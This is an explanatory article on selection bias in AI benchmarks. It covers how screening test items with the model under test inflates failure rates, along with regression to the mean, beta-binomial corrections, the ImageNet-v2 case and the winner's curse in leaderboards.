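# Selection Effects When Test Items Are Chosen Using the Model Under Test

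## What it means to choose test items with the model being tested

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of questions or tasks used to measure what a model can do or how often it goes wrong. Evaluators can draw the questions at random from the material they care about. But they often try candidate questions on a model first and keep the ones it fails, because a test that every good model passes can't tell those models apart. The score on the finished test then depends partly on the model's behavior and partly on how the questions were picked. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect. It can make a model look much worse than it is in ordinary use, and make a later model look improved when it is no better.

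### Terms, and an invented pool of prompts

An *item* is one question, prompt or task in an evaluation. Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. The *item failure probability*, written p, is the chance that a given model fails a given item on one run. Many items have a p somewhere between 0 and 1, even for the strongest models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models a set of questions that most people find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% under a stricter score that demands success across repeated runs and across close variants of each question. (Some of that drop comes from the variants and some from the repetition.)

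The *item pool* is the full collection of candidate items from which evaluators select a test. A model's *overall failure rate* is its average failure probability over the pool, before any selection. For a pool of N items:

overall failure rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

If the pool is meant to represent real use, the average should weight each prompt by how often users send it.

A *construction model* is a model whose answers help decide which items stay in the test, and the *tested model* is the one whose score the evaluators report. They may be the same model. A *screening run* is the run whose results decide which items stay. A *fresh run* is a new run on the kept items, and its results play no part in selecting them. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, used eight attempts at each mathematics problem to select those of middling difficulty, then made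 128 new attempts at every kept problem and used only the new attempts for its baseline.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 prompts, the model has a failure probability of 0.02 on 9,000 prompts and 0.5 on the other 1,000. One run through the pool should produce about 9,000 × 0.02 = 180 failures on the easy prompts and 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 on the hard ones. The total is 680 failures, an overall failure rate of 6.8%.

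Suppose an evaluator does one such screening run and keeps every prompt the model fails. About 680 prompts survive, though chance would move that number by 20 or so between runs. The recorded failure rate on these prompts is 100%, as it would be for any model that failed at least one prompt. The kept set includes about 180 prompts that the model gets right 49 times in 50, and it leaves out about 500 hard prompts that the model is just as likely to fail as the 500 or so it includes.

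### Four kinds of information behind a selection

In the invented pool, the evaluator decides whether to keep an item by looking at the tested model's own answer to it. The kept items include some the model often fails and some it failed by chance, so the screening result exaggerates the model's failure rate even on those items. Running the model on them again removes that exaggeration, but they still don't represent the whole pool.

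Evaluators may instead choose each item using *a related or earlier model's answer to it*. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they work this way for each later model. The tested model's luck doesn't affect which items are chosen, because that model hasn't answered them yet. The selection affects its score only to the extent that both models find the same items difficult, which evaluators seldom know in advance.

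*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, combines both situations, and its selection method could favor the models used to build it. It kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Refusal is the safe response to such questions, so the screening kept questions that some of those families had already handled well. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, was used in both the screening and the final evaluation. The other screening families in the evaluation were represented by different versions. *JMedEthicBench* acknowledges that a model may gain an advantage simply because its behavior shaped the test.

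There is some evidence that choosing items using a model's own answers produces a different test from choosing them using a related model's answers. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used the Qwen3 series of models to pick subsets of six benchmarks, then checked how well those subsets distinguished between models in the older Qwen2.5 series. The subsets did well on all six benchmarks, but subsets picked using the Qwen2.5 models themselves did better on all six. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from a better-fitting test and how much is an artifact of choosing and checking the subsets with the same models.

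Items can also be selected by *a prediction of difficulty made before any answer*. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) chose passages of several sentences for *Adversarial NLI*, a test of whether a statement follows from a passage, because they expected longer passages to yield harder examples. The first run on items chosen this way is a fresh run, so its score is a fair measure of the model on those items, though they may still be harder than the pool as a whole.

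Last, the choice can depend on *the tested model's answers to other items*, as when a computerized exam gives a harder question after a correct answer. Luck on one question then affects which question comes next, but it doesn't affect the result on that next question. Because two models will have faced different questions, evaluators can't compare their raw percentages directly and need a statistical model of item difficulty.

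Real procedures mix these rules. The writers whom Nie and colleagues hired saw the model's answer to each attempt and kept trying until it made a mistake or they ran out of tries. They learned from its earlier answers, but whether an item was kept for the test depended on the model's answer to that item.

### Why evaluators select

The most common reason for choosing items this way is saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 benchmarks, defines as the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models. In the invented pool, nine in ten prompts have a 98% success rate, and an evaluator comparing two good models would spend most of the budget on them. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), Gupta, Ross and colleagues removed questions that seven leading open models all answered correctly with high confidence,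 along with near-duplicates and questions that the models had probably seen in training. Their filter cut ARC, a set of school science questions, by 69% and hardly changed the ranking of the models. They kept a random tenth of the easy questions so that evaluators could still detect if a future model lost the ability to answer them.

Failures can also be too rare to find by sampling. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will contain no failures about nine times in ten. Rare failures are also hard to find when people search for them deliberately. In the examples Nie and colleagues collected, the share of confirmed model errors fell from 18% in the first round to 8% in the second, which used a stronger model. The average time per confirmed error rose from 199 seconds to 355. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes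 an automated search that aimed to save 50 questions per model for each attribute, such as sex or race. Some models showed so little bias that the search reached its limit of 20 rounds before saving enough questions. For race, the authors filled the gap with questions from a different model.

Human review also takes time. In Adversarial NLI, two people had to confirm each model error, with a third to break ties. It makes sense to run an automatic check first and have people review only what is left. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) did this, logging over 70,000 attempts and sending experts only the 13,000 or so questions that frontier models had failed.

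Some researchers also defend selection on principle. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, argue that if a system is to deal with people in critical settings, its worst case is much more interesting than its average case. That is a good reason to look for failures, but the share of failures among items chosen this way is still not an estimate of how often the system fails overall.

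### From SWAG to the screened tests of 2026

Researchers used models to help pick test items well before today's chatbots. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) cites an early example from 2012, Zweig and Burges's work with n-gram language models, simple programs that predict a word from the few words before it.

The practice became prominent with Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, a test of common sense in which a model reads the start of a video caption and picks the right continuation out of four. They worried about annotation artifacts, which are habits of style in human writing that unintentionally give away the right answer. So they had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and chose among them with a procedure they named adversarial filtering. Each pass split the data at random, trained a classifier on one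 part, and then, in the other part, replaced wrong endings that the classifier had easily spotted with ones it rated as more plausible. After many passes, the classifiers' accuracy had dropped from about 60% to nearly chance. These classifiers used only surface features such as length and word choice, so they were much cruder than the models that later took the test. People scored 88% on the finished test, and the best models of the time scored below 60%.

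That margin did not last, because BERT, a language model that Google released the same year, soon passed 86%. In response, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) ran adversarial filtering again, with BERT as the classifier and a better language model writing the wrong endings. People scored 95.6% on the new test, and the large version of BERT scored 47.3%. BERT was now both a construction model and a tested model. *HellaSwag* recommended this arrangement as a general policy, in which benchmarks evolve together with the models and each generation of models helps to build the next test.

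Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, distinguish filtering, which starts from existing material, from collection with a model in the loop, where people write new items while a model answers them live. Adversarial NLI is the best-known early example of model-in-the-loop collection. Its test sets contain only confirmed model errors, so the BERT model used to collect the first round scores 0% on that round's test set. Kiela and colleagues turned the method into a public web platform, Dynabench, which opened with four tasks, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

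Humanity's Last Exam had applied the method to expert-level questions by 2025, and Humanity's First Exam applied it to elementary ones in 2026. For the latter, Kelly and colleagues ran each candidate question four times on each of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, and required at least one wrong answer across the twenty runs. This screen is lenient, since a question that each model fails only 2% of the time would still pass it about a third of the time, if the runs are independent. That helps explain how leading models can score 96% to 98% on a screened test.

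### Three quantities a reader may want

In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) review 257 papers going back to 1981 and list the choice between typical and adversarial test items among 22 recurring concerns. They find no single right answer, because the choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. That purpose also determines which number a reader should look for.

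Someone deciding whether to release a model to the public mostly wants to know the overall failure rate. In the invented pool that rate is 6.8%, but a reader can calculate it only by knowing that the evaluator kept 680 of the 10,000 prompts it screened.

A developer trying to repair known faults has more use for the failure rate on this fixed set, meaning the model's average failure probability over its items. The 100% from the screening run is wrong for this quantity too, because no prompt in the invented pool has a failure probability above 0.5, so the average over any selection from it cannot exceed 50%. Measuring this quantity requires results that were not used in the selection. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) shows one way to guarantee that, which is to choose a small set of programming tasks using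 past runs and score it only on strictly later runs.

A researcher ranking systems wants to know the difference between two models' scores. That difference can be informative even if both scores are far from the overall rates, provided that the selection affects both models equally. There is little reason to expect equal effects when one of the models was used in choosing the items.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues against absolute scores. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero, so the zero is almost no evidence about its ability. Careful annotators disagree on many language questions that require judgment, so a tester could do the same to a competent person by collecting the questions on which that person sides with the minority. Bowman treats comparisons between models as a largely separate matter in that paper.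 In a later set of lecture slides, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman also rejects such tests for general rankings but sees promise in them for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. The argument about zero scores is decisive against the result a model got while it was being used to select the items. It has less force against a fresh run, or against the score of a model that wasn't used in the selection. How informative those scores are depends on how the evaluators chose the items.

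## Why the failure rate falls when the same model is tested again

In the invented pool, the evaluator kept 680 prompts because the model failed them, so the screening run shows a failure rate of 100% on those prompts. If the evaluator runs the unchanged model on them again the next day, the model should fail only about 254, or 37.3%. This drop is an example of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of items chosen for extreme results to give less extreme results when measured again. An evaluator who doesn't expect the drop could easily mistake it for an improvement, especially after changing the model slightly between runs.

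### The expected failure rate on a fresh run

Take one prompt with failure probability p. The evaluator keeps it if the model fails it in the screening run, which happens with probability p. The chance that the model fails it in the screening run and then again in a fresh run is p × p, or p². (This assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that luck in one run doesn't carry over to the next.)

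Now write E[ ] for the average over the whole pool. Out of N prompts, the evaluator should expect to keep N × E[p], and the model should fail N × E[p²] of those again. Dividing the second number by the first gives:

expected fresh-run failure rate = E[p²] / E[p]

In the invented pool, E[p] is 0.068 and E[p²] is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.02536, so E[p²]/E[p] is 0.373. Counting prompts gives the same answer. The model fails about 4 of the 180 easy prompts again and about 250 of the 500 hard ones.

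The variance of p, a measure of how much the prompts differ in difficulty, equals E[p²] − E[p]². Substituting that into the formula gives a second version of it:

expected fresh-run failure rate = mean of p + (variance of p / mean of p)

If every prompt in the pool had the same failure probability of 6.8%, the variance would be zero, the kept prompts would be no harder than the rest, and the fresh-run rate would fall to 6.8%. At the other extreme, the model might always fail 680 of the prompts and never fail the others, and then it would fail all 680 again. Both of these pools, and the original one, produce about 680 failures in a single run, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from one run. The evaluator can distinguish them by running the kept prompts again, because the share that the model fails again estimates E[p²] / E[p].

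The same reasoning covers other selection rules. An item's *inclusion probability*, π, is the chance that the selection procedure puts it in the test. The expected fresh-run rate is then E[p × π] / E[π]. If the evaluator runs each prompt once and keeps those that the model fails, π is p. If the evaluator runs each prompt twice and keeps only those that the model fails both times, π is p² and the expected rate rises to 49.3%. This is close to the hard prompts' 50% because only about 4 of the 9,000 easy prompts are kept. But the stricter rule discards three quarters of the hard prompts.

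| Rule for keeping a prompt (invented pool) | Prompts kept | Failure rate on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10,000 | 6.8% |
| At least one failure in 20 runs | about 3,990 | 14.0% |
| At least one failure in 2 runs | about 1,106 | 34.5% |
| One failure in 1 run | about 680 | 37.3% |
| Two failures in 2 runs | about 254 | 49.3% |

### Predicting from several screening runs

Evaluators rarely know the failure probabilities in their pool, so they have to assume how those probabilities are distributed. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b, with a mean of a / (a + b). When a is small and b is larger, most items have a failure probability near zero and a few have a much higher one.

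Suppose p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution across the pool, and the model fails an item k times in n screening runs. By Bayes' rule, the failure probabilities of items with that record follow a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) distribution. Their average is the expected failure rate on a fresh run:

expected fresh-run failure rate = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

This is the beta-binomial model. It treats each item as if it already had *a* failures and *b* passes, then adds the new results.

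In a hypothetical pool where items' failure rates follow a Beta(0.5, 6.5) distribution, the overall failure rate is 0.5 / 7, or 7.1%. If the model failed an item in its only screening run, the item's expected failure rate on a fresh run is 1.5 / 8, or about 19%. If the model failed it in all four of four screening runs, the expected rate is 4.5 / 11, or 41%, even though the observed failure rate is 100%. The expected rate would reach 90% only after 58 failures in a row.

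The prediction is a weighted average of the item's own record and the pool's average. The record gets a weight of n / (n + a + b), which here is 4/11, and the pool average gets the other 7/11. More screening runs shift the weight toward the record. With only a few runs per item, an evaluator who treats the raw record as the item's true failure rate will overstate that rate, most of all when reporting only the worst item.

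Evaluators cannot apply one standard discount to every test. The beta pool and the invented pool have almost the same overall failure rate, about 7%, but the expected failure rate after a single failure is 19% in the beta pool and 37% in the invented pool, because the invented pool has about two and a half times the variance. The shape of the distribution also matters. If a pool contains a cluster of items that the model always fails, many of the items with four failures out of four will come from that cluster, and a smooth beta curve will overestimate the drop. It is safer to run part of the pool several times and check that the curve fits the results.

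### What temperature 0 removes and what it leaves

Much of the randomness in a language model's answers comes from sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable option, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, apart from occasional differences caused by small hardware rounding errors.

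An evaluator who screens items at temperature 0 and then repeats the run exactly will see a failure rate close to 100% again. Using temperature 0 removes only the sampling noise, so regression to the mean is still possible. The result can still depend on the exact wording of the prompt, the grader and the software around the model.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReliableEval* that models are highly sensitive to phrasing, but standard benchmarks typically report performance on a single prompt. They propose scoring a model over many rewordings that keep the meaning the same, and give a method for estimating how many rewordings an evaluation needs. Even at temperature 0, the evaluator's choice of wording is a random draw from all the ways a user might have asked the question. Suppose each failure probability in the invented pool were the share of equivalent wordings on which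 the model fails, instead of the share of runs. If the evaluator tried one wording of each prompt, kept the failures and then tried another wording of those, the failure rate would again fall to 37.3%, a drop that an exact rerun would not reveal.

Graders make mistakes too, and many benchmarks use a second language model as the grader. Humanity's Last Exam uses OpenAI's o3-mini. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 98 rejected answers to physics questions from that exam and attributed 4 to grader mistakes, 8 to model mistakes, and 86 to errors in the benchmark itself. A fresh run corrects only for mistakes that vary from run to run. If the grader rejects the same correct answer every time, the model will keep failing that item.

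Failures in the surrounding software can also look like failures of the model. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested 14 models on engineering mechanics problems. If a connection to OpenAI's models stalled, they retried once and then scored the problem as a failure. GPT-5.5 failed three of the 25 problems in the main solving test this way. If they had been using GPT-5.5 to screen problems, those three would have gone into the test as problems it couldn't solve.

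### How noisy selection made ImageNet-v2 harder

The best-documented case of this effect comes from image recognition, where the noise was in human judgments. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers have long used to train and test image classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They wanted to know whether high scores on ImageNet reflected general ability or only familiarity with that test. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

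Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally difficult. For each image they measured a *selection frequency*, the share of paid annotators who judged that the image matched its label. Images with a high selection frequency are easier for both people and classifiers. The team chose new images from the photo site Flickr so that their selection frequencies matched those of ImageNet. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, 4 of the 10 new goldfish pictures would come from that range.

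But each selection frequency was a noisy estimate from only about ten annotators. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed how this noise could make the new set harder. The makers of ImageNet had already removed most of the doubtful images, while the Flickr candidates still included many. When a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both have a measured frequency of 0.75, the Flickr image's measurement is more likely to be too high by chance, and its true frequency is probably lower than the ImageNet image's. Matching images by measured frequency therefore pairs the originals with new images that are, on average, harder to recognize.

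They compare this to matching two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile are rigged to always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. No analysis of those ten flips can tell the kept coins from the rigged ones, but flipping them another ten times would reveal the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues also worked through a simplified version in which the candidates' true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution and those of the original images follow Beta(α + 1, β). With n annotators per image, a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered candidates. If α and β are both 2, for example, ten annotators give shares of 71% and 29%. The bias shrinks as n grows but never disappears. These shares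 equal the weights in the beta-binomial prediction above, with annotators in place of screening runs.

To measure the bias, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image in ImageNet-v2, and a subset of the original images, to 40 annotators. In the first study, the new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones (73% against 71%). In the new measurements, they had a lower one (80.7% against 85.2%). Both averages rose, probably because the second study screened its annotators, so the two studies aren't perfectly comparable. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also reanalyzed the original data. When they chose images using five annotators' judgments and checked them against the remaining judgments, the selection frequencies from the first five were 2 to 3 points too high. When they repeated the matching with five annotators instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from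 12 to 14 points, as it should if noise is part of the cause.

They then estimated how much of the average 11.7-point accuracy drop would remain if the two sets truly matched. Matching on the new 40-annotator readings reduced it to 5.7 points, which was still too high because those readings are also noisy and matching on them brings back some of the bias. A standard correction, which recalculates the result with one annotator left out at a time to see how the bias depends on the number of annotators, reduced it to 4.6. Finally, they modeled the true selection frequencies directly with a mixture of three beta distributions, and 3.6 points remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5. The other 8 points or so of the original drop came from the matching.

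The remaining 3.6 points may reflect other differences between the sets or some overfitting to the original test. Most of the apparent weakness in the classifiers came from choosing images based on noisy measurements and then treating those measurements as accurate. New measurements give an unbiased average for each set, but using them to sort individual items, or to match items across two sets by difficulty, introduces the bias again.

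### Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's Last Exam sent its expert reviewers only questions that frontier models had failed. Failing meant not solving an exact-answer question, or doing worse on average than random guessing on a multiple-choice question.

If the models' answers never varied, the models used for screening would have scored zero on the exact-answer questions in the finished exam. But every model Phan and colleagues evaluated scored above zero. Scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which took only the text questions, and o1 scored 8.0%. They put this down to noise, since a model sometimes guesses right on a question it got wrong before, and its screening results on multiple-choice questions may have been worse than chance. They could have screened again to remove these questions, but decided to leave them in.

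They also warned that small changes in scores near zero are "not strongly indicative of progress". About 24% of the exam's questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options each, so a model that guessed at random on those and got everything else wrong would score up to 4.8%. Four of the eight models in the first results scored less than that. A change of a point or two in that range may only reflect different guesses.

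Most of the models still failed over 90% of the questions, so regression to the mean was much weaker here than in the invented pool. The screening had left mainly questions that models fail almost every time, some because they are very hard and some because the official answer is wrong.

In Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, the top models get nearly all the questions right, even though these were also screened. To pass the screening, a question needed only one wrong answer in twenty runs. The runs used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and its smaller Flash-Lite version, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, easy for people and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Kelly and colleagues ended up with 321 such questions, which they call seeds.

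A rule this lenient barely raises the failure rate. If five models all had the failure probabilities of the invented pool, the rule would select nearly 4,000 of the 10,000 prompts after twenty runs, and the failure rate on a fresh run would be 14%. The rule also selects questions that only one of the models fails. If Flash-Lite, the small model of the group, fails a question half the time and the four stronger models never fail it, the question has a 94% chance of being selected.

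The finished exam contains 136 groups of four questions. Each group has one seed and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The seeds had to be questions that a model had failed. A variation written later isn't affected by chance in the seed's screening run, although it probably shares whatever made the seed difficult.

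GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the highest score, was not one of the five used for screening, so its first attempt at each question was already a fresh run. If any of the five screening models takes the finished exam, it will also make new attempts, so its score won't include the errors that got questions selected. But the set of questions will still partly reflect that model's weaknesses.

### Fresh runs and new items

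To correct for noise in the screening run, the evaluator can discard that run's results and test the model again. In the invented pool, the failure rate in one fresh run on the 680 kept prompts would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the model's true rate on them, and more runs would narrow that margin. The evaluator must not then use the new results to filter the prompts again. Dropping the prompts that the model passed this time would leave about 254 prompts with a failure rate of 100%, which would fall to 49.3% in the next run.

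Yang and Wang's study shows how unreliable a single run can be. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol solved 23 of the 25 problems in its first run. Over three runs, it solved 16 problems every time, 8 some of the time and 1 never. A test made from its first-run failures would have contained two problems, one of which the model solved later. The test would have left out seven problems that the model solved in the first run but later failed at least once.

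A single fresh run can also mislead, because a change may have affected every item at once. Yang and Wang also gave models 30 problems made impossible by a deliberate flaw, and counted how many each model rejected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs. In a new round of testing that began about a day after the first, it rejected only 12, although the prompts, the software and the reported model name were the same. If results on different problems varied independently, chance would usually move the count by only two or three. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its behavior varies more than three runs had shown. The formulas above assume that each item's failure probability stays fixed and that runs are independent, so fresh runs are best spread over several days.

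Another option is to replace the items, as Yang and Wang did for their main set of problems. Their first set was the hardest tenth of a pool, ranked by a measure that used no model's answers. It was too easy, and most models solved at least 45 of its 52 problems. Yang and Wang then designed new families of problems. Each family is a template, such as a beam resting on ground that can push up on it but not pull it down, and a computer fills in different values to generate any number of problems.

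Claude Sonnet 5 attempted three trial problems from each family. A family was kept if the model's answers were off by more than 1% on at least two of the three problems and by more than 5% on at least one. Four families passed this screen, and one that Sonnet 5 could solve was dropped. A fifth family in the final set came from later calibration runs. The actual test used five new problems per family, with numbers that didn't overlap with those in the trial problems.

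In the four families that passed the screen, Sonnet 5 had failed at least 8 of the 12 trial problems (67%), but it failed 9 of the 20 new ones (45%). In one family, a steel beam with two spans, it solved all five new problems after failing at least two of the three trial ones. With so few problems per family, these percentages are rough. Some of the improvement may also come from the scoring, which allowed a wider margin on answers very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Still, we would expect a drop from regression to the mean when three trial problems decide whether a family stays.

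Rerunning the old problems corrects for an unlucky run, while drawing new numbers also corrects for trial problems that happened to be unusually hard for their family. Neither changes which families are in the test. Yang and Wang note that because the choice of families depended on a model's answers, comparisons of solving ability involving Sonnet 5 are biased even with new draws. Sonnet 5 solved 13 of 25 problems across all five families. This fairly estimates how well it handles these five kinds of problem, but not its ability in engineering mechanics as a whole, because the test leaves out the one family it did well on in the screening.

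The same limit applies to the invented pool, where the 37.3% failure rate from a fresh run is correct for the 680 kept prompts but more than five times the overall rate of 6.8%. Running those prompts a hundred more times would make the 37.3% more precise but would not bring it closer to 6.8%.

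## Why the worst prompt or category found looks worse than it is

Evaluators often want to report the worst case they found, such as the prompt a model fails most often or the topic on which it makes the most mistakes. They rank many candidates by observed failure rate and take the top one. That rate is usually too high, because the top candidate is there partly because it is hard and partly because the model happened to fail on it more often than it normally would. This overestimate, which arises when someone reports the most extreme of many noisy measurements without correction, is called the *winner's curse*. It is a form of regression to the mean, but it affects a single extreme candidate, so the error can be much larger than the average error over a whole set of kept items.

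### A thousand prompts with the same failure rate

In an invented example, an evaluator runs each of 1,000 prompts ten times, and the model fails every prompt with the same probability, 0.1. Each prompt has a chance of about 0.0016 of failing five or more times, so the evaluator should expect about 1.6 such prompts and has an 80% chance of seeing at least one. On average, the prompt with the most failures has an observed failure rate of about 50%, five times its true rate.

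An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this selection. For five failures in ten runs, a standard 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%, which excludes the true failure rate of 10%. The interval would be valid if the evaluator had picked the prompt in advance, but it doesn't account for the 999 other prompts that could have had the most failures instead.

### What the size of the error depends on

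The overestimate grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of runs per candidate. This table shows the highest observed failure rate among the prompts, on average, when every prompt has a true failure rate of 10%.

| Prompts ranked | 10 runs each | 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15% |
| 100 | 39% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 23% |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 adds about nine points to it with ten runs per prompt, and about two points with a hundred.

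The error also depends on how much the candidates' true failure rates differ. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 prompts have a failure probability of 0.5 and the rest stay at 0.1. With ten runs each, the top prompt will almost always be one of those ten, and its observed failure rate will average about 74%. The evaluator has found a prompt with a high true failure rate, and overstates that rate by about 24 points instead of 40.

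Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that combines all three influences. Let e be the standard deviation of the noise in each measurement, s the standard deviation of the candidates' true values, and κ the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard bell curve. κ is about 1.0 for 4 candidates, 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 1,000. If the noise and the true values both follow bell curves, and the noise is independent between candidates, then:

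expected overestimate for the top candidate = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

If the candidates are all the same, s is zero and the overestimate is κ × e, so quadrupling the number of runs halves both e and the overestimate. If the candidates differ much more than the noise, the overestimate is close to κ × e² / s, and quadrupling the runs cuts it to a quarter. The formula is only a rough guide when failures are rare and runs are few. For 1,000 identical prompts with ten runs each, it gives an overestimate of 31 points, but the exact figure is 40, because counts of rare failures have a longer upper tail than a bell curve.

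The same effect applies to categories, but it also depends on their size. If every category has the same true failure rate, one with 10 prompts is far more likely to have the highest measured rate than one with 1,000, because its measured rate is noisier. A ranking of categories by failure rate will therefore tend to have small categories at both ends.

### From auctions to the optimizer's curse

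When several companies estimate the value of the same oil field and the highest bidder gets it, the winner has probably estimated too high. This is called the winner's curse. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same problem for anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one that looks best, and they named it the optimizer's curse. As Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer’s curse*, taking the option with the best estimate can be entirely sensible, even though the estimate will be too optimistic. An evaluator with time to investigate only one prompt should usually pick the one with the most failures, but shouldn't trust its measured failure rate.

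Smith and Winkler's example had three options, each with an estimate whose noise had a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one turns out 0.85 worse than its estimate on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* that a simulation error had made the curse look too mild in the original paper. With true values spaced 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. It falls to 0.07 only when the values are spaced 3 apart, and the option with the best estimate is then the best one 98% of the time.

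### JANUS and the search for error patterns

Evaluators often look for where a model's errors concentrate by comparing many groups of questions, such as long and short ones, and reporting the largest difference. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure, JANUS, for checking such patterns before reporting them.

The auditor starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, chosen without looking at the test errors, and splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, JANUS calculates the *lift*, which is the error rate on discovery examples with the property minus the rate on those without it. It then makes decoys by randomly shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the examples. A decoy has as many yes labels as the original property but no real connection to the errors, so the lifts of many decoys show how large a difference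 chance alone can produce.

Next, JANUS sets a threshold for the size of the lift, using this estimate:

estimated share of false patterns = (number of real properties × share of decoys that pass) / number of real properties that pass

It uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is 10% or less. Each property that passes is then tested on the holdout set, where the same group must have the higher error rate by at least ten percentage points.

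Repantis and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In a controlled task of 160 questions, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup, and others were made harder by requiring three. The model answered 102 correctly. JANUS confirmed six of ten candidate properties, five of them involving the long chains of lookups. Chains of three lookups raised the error rate by 67 points on the discovery set and 48 on the holdout set. For three of the six properties, though, the increase was slightly or clearly larger on the holdout set.

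They also tried two public benchmarks of questions about documents. On MuSiQue, the model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly, and none of the seven properties passed the discovery stage. On LongBench v2, it got 56 of 115 right, and none of the 41 properties passed. SliceLine, a tool that searches for groups with high error rates, did find groups that might have tempted an auditor, including one in LongBench v2 with 93% errors.

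In a side analysis of LongBench v2 that used a simpler threshold, only one of 34 properties passed the decoy stage: a high density of entity phrases. Examples with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest on the discovery set, but only 5 points lower on the holdout set. Selection probably exaggerated the original difference, though with so few examples a real difference remains possible.

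The lack of confirmed patterns on the two benchmarks is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points or more for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. The decoys also offered no clear advantage over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, which selected the same six properties in the controlled task and none on the benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that every pattern was false, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of the trials modeled on LongBench v2, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the JANUS figure to about 4%.

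Even a confirmed lift can be somewhat too large. A property with a true difference of ten points passes the last stage only if its holdout result is ten or more, so the holdout results that pass will average more than ten. An unbiased estimate would need examples that were not used to select the property or to confirm it.

### When the selected object is a model or an instruction

The same curse affects leaderboards, but there evaluators select a model and test every candidate on the same items. The noise comes mainly from which tasks happen to be on the benchmark, and the winner's score is too good instead of too bad. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULER, a report that estimates how much of a leader's score is luck. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustments to the top score ranged from 0.09 percentage points on WildBench (988 prompts) to 3.86 on the instruction-following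 part of LiveBench (50 prompts).

In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%. RULER lowers both scores by 0.9 points, which is more than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Thirteen of the 173 systems were too close to the top for the benchmark to separate them reliably.

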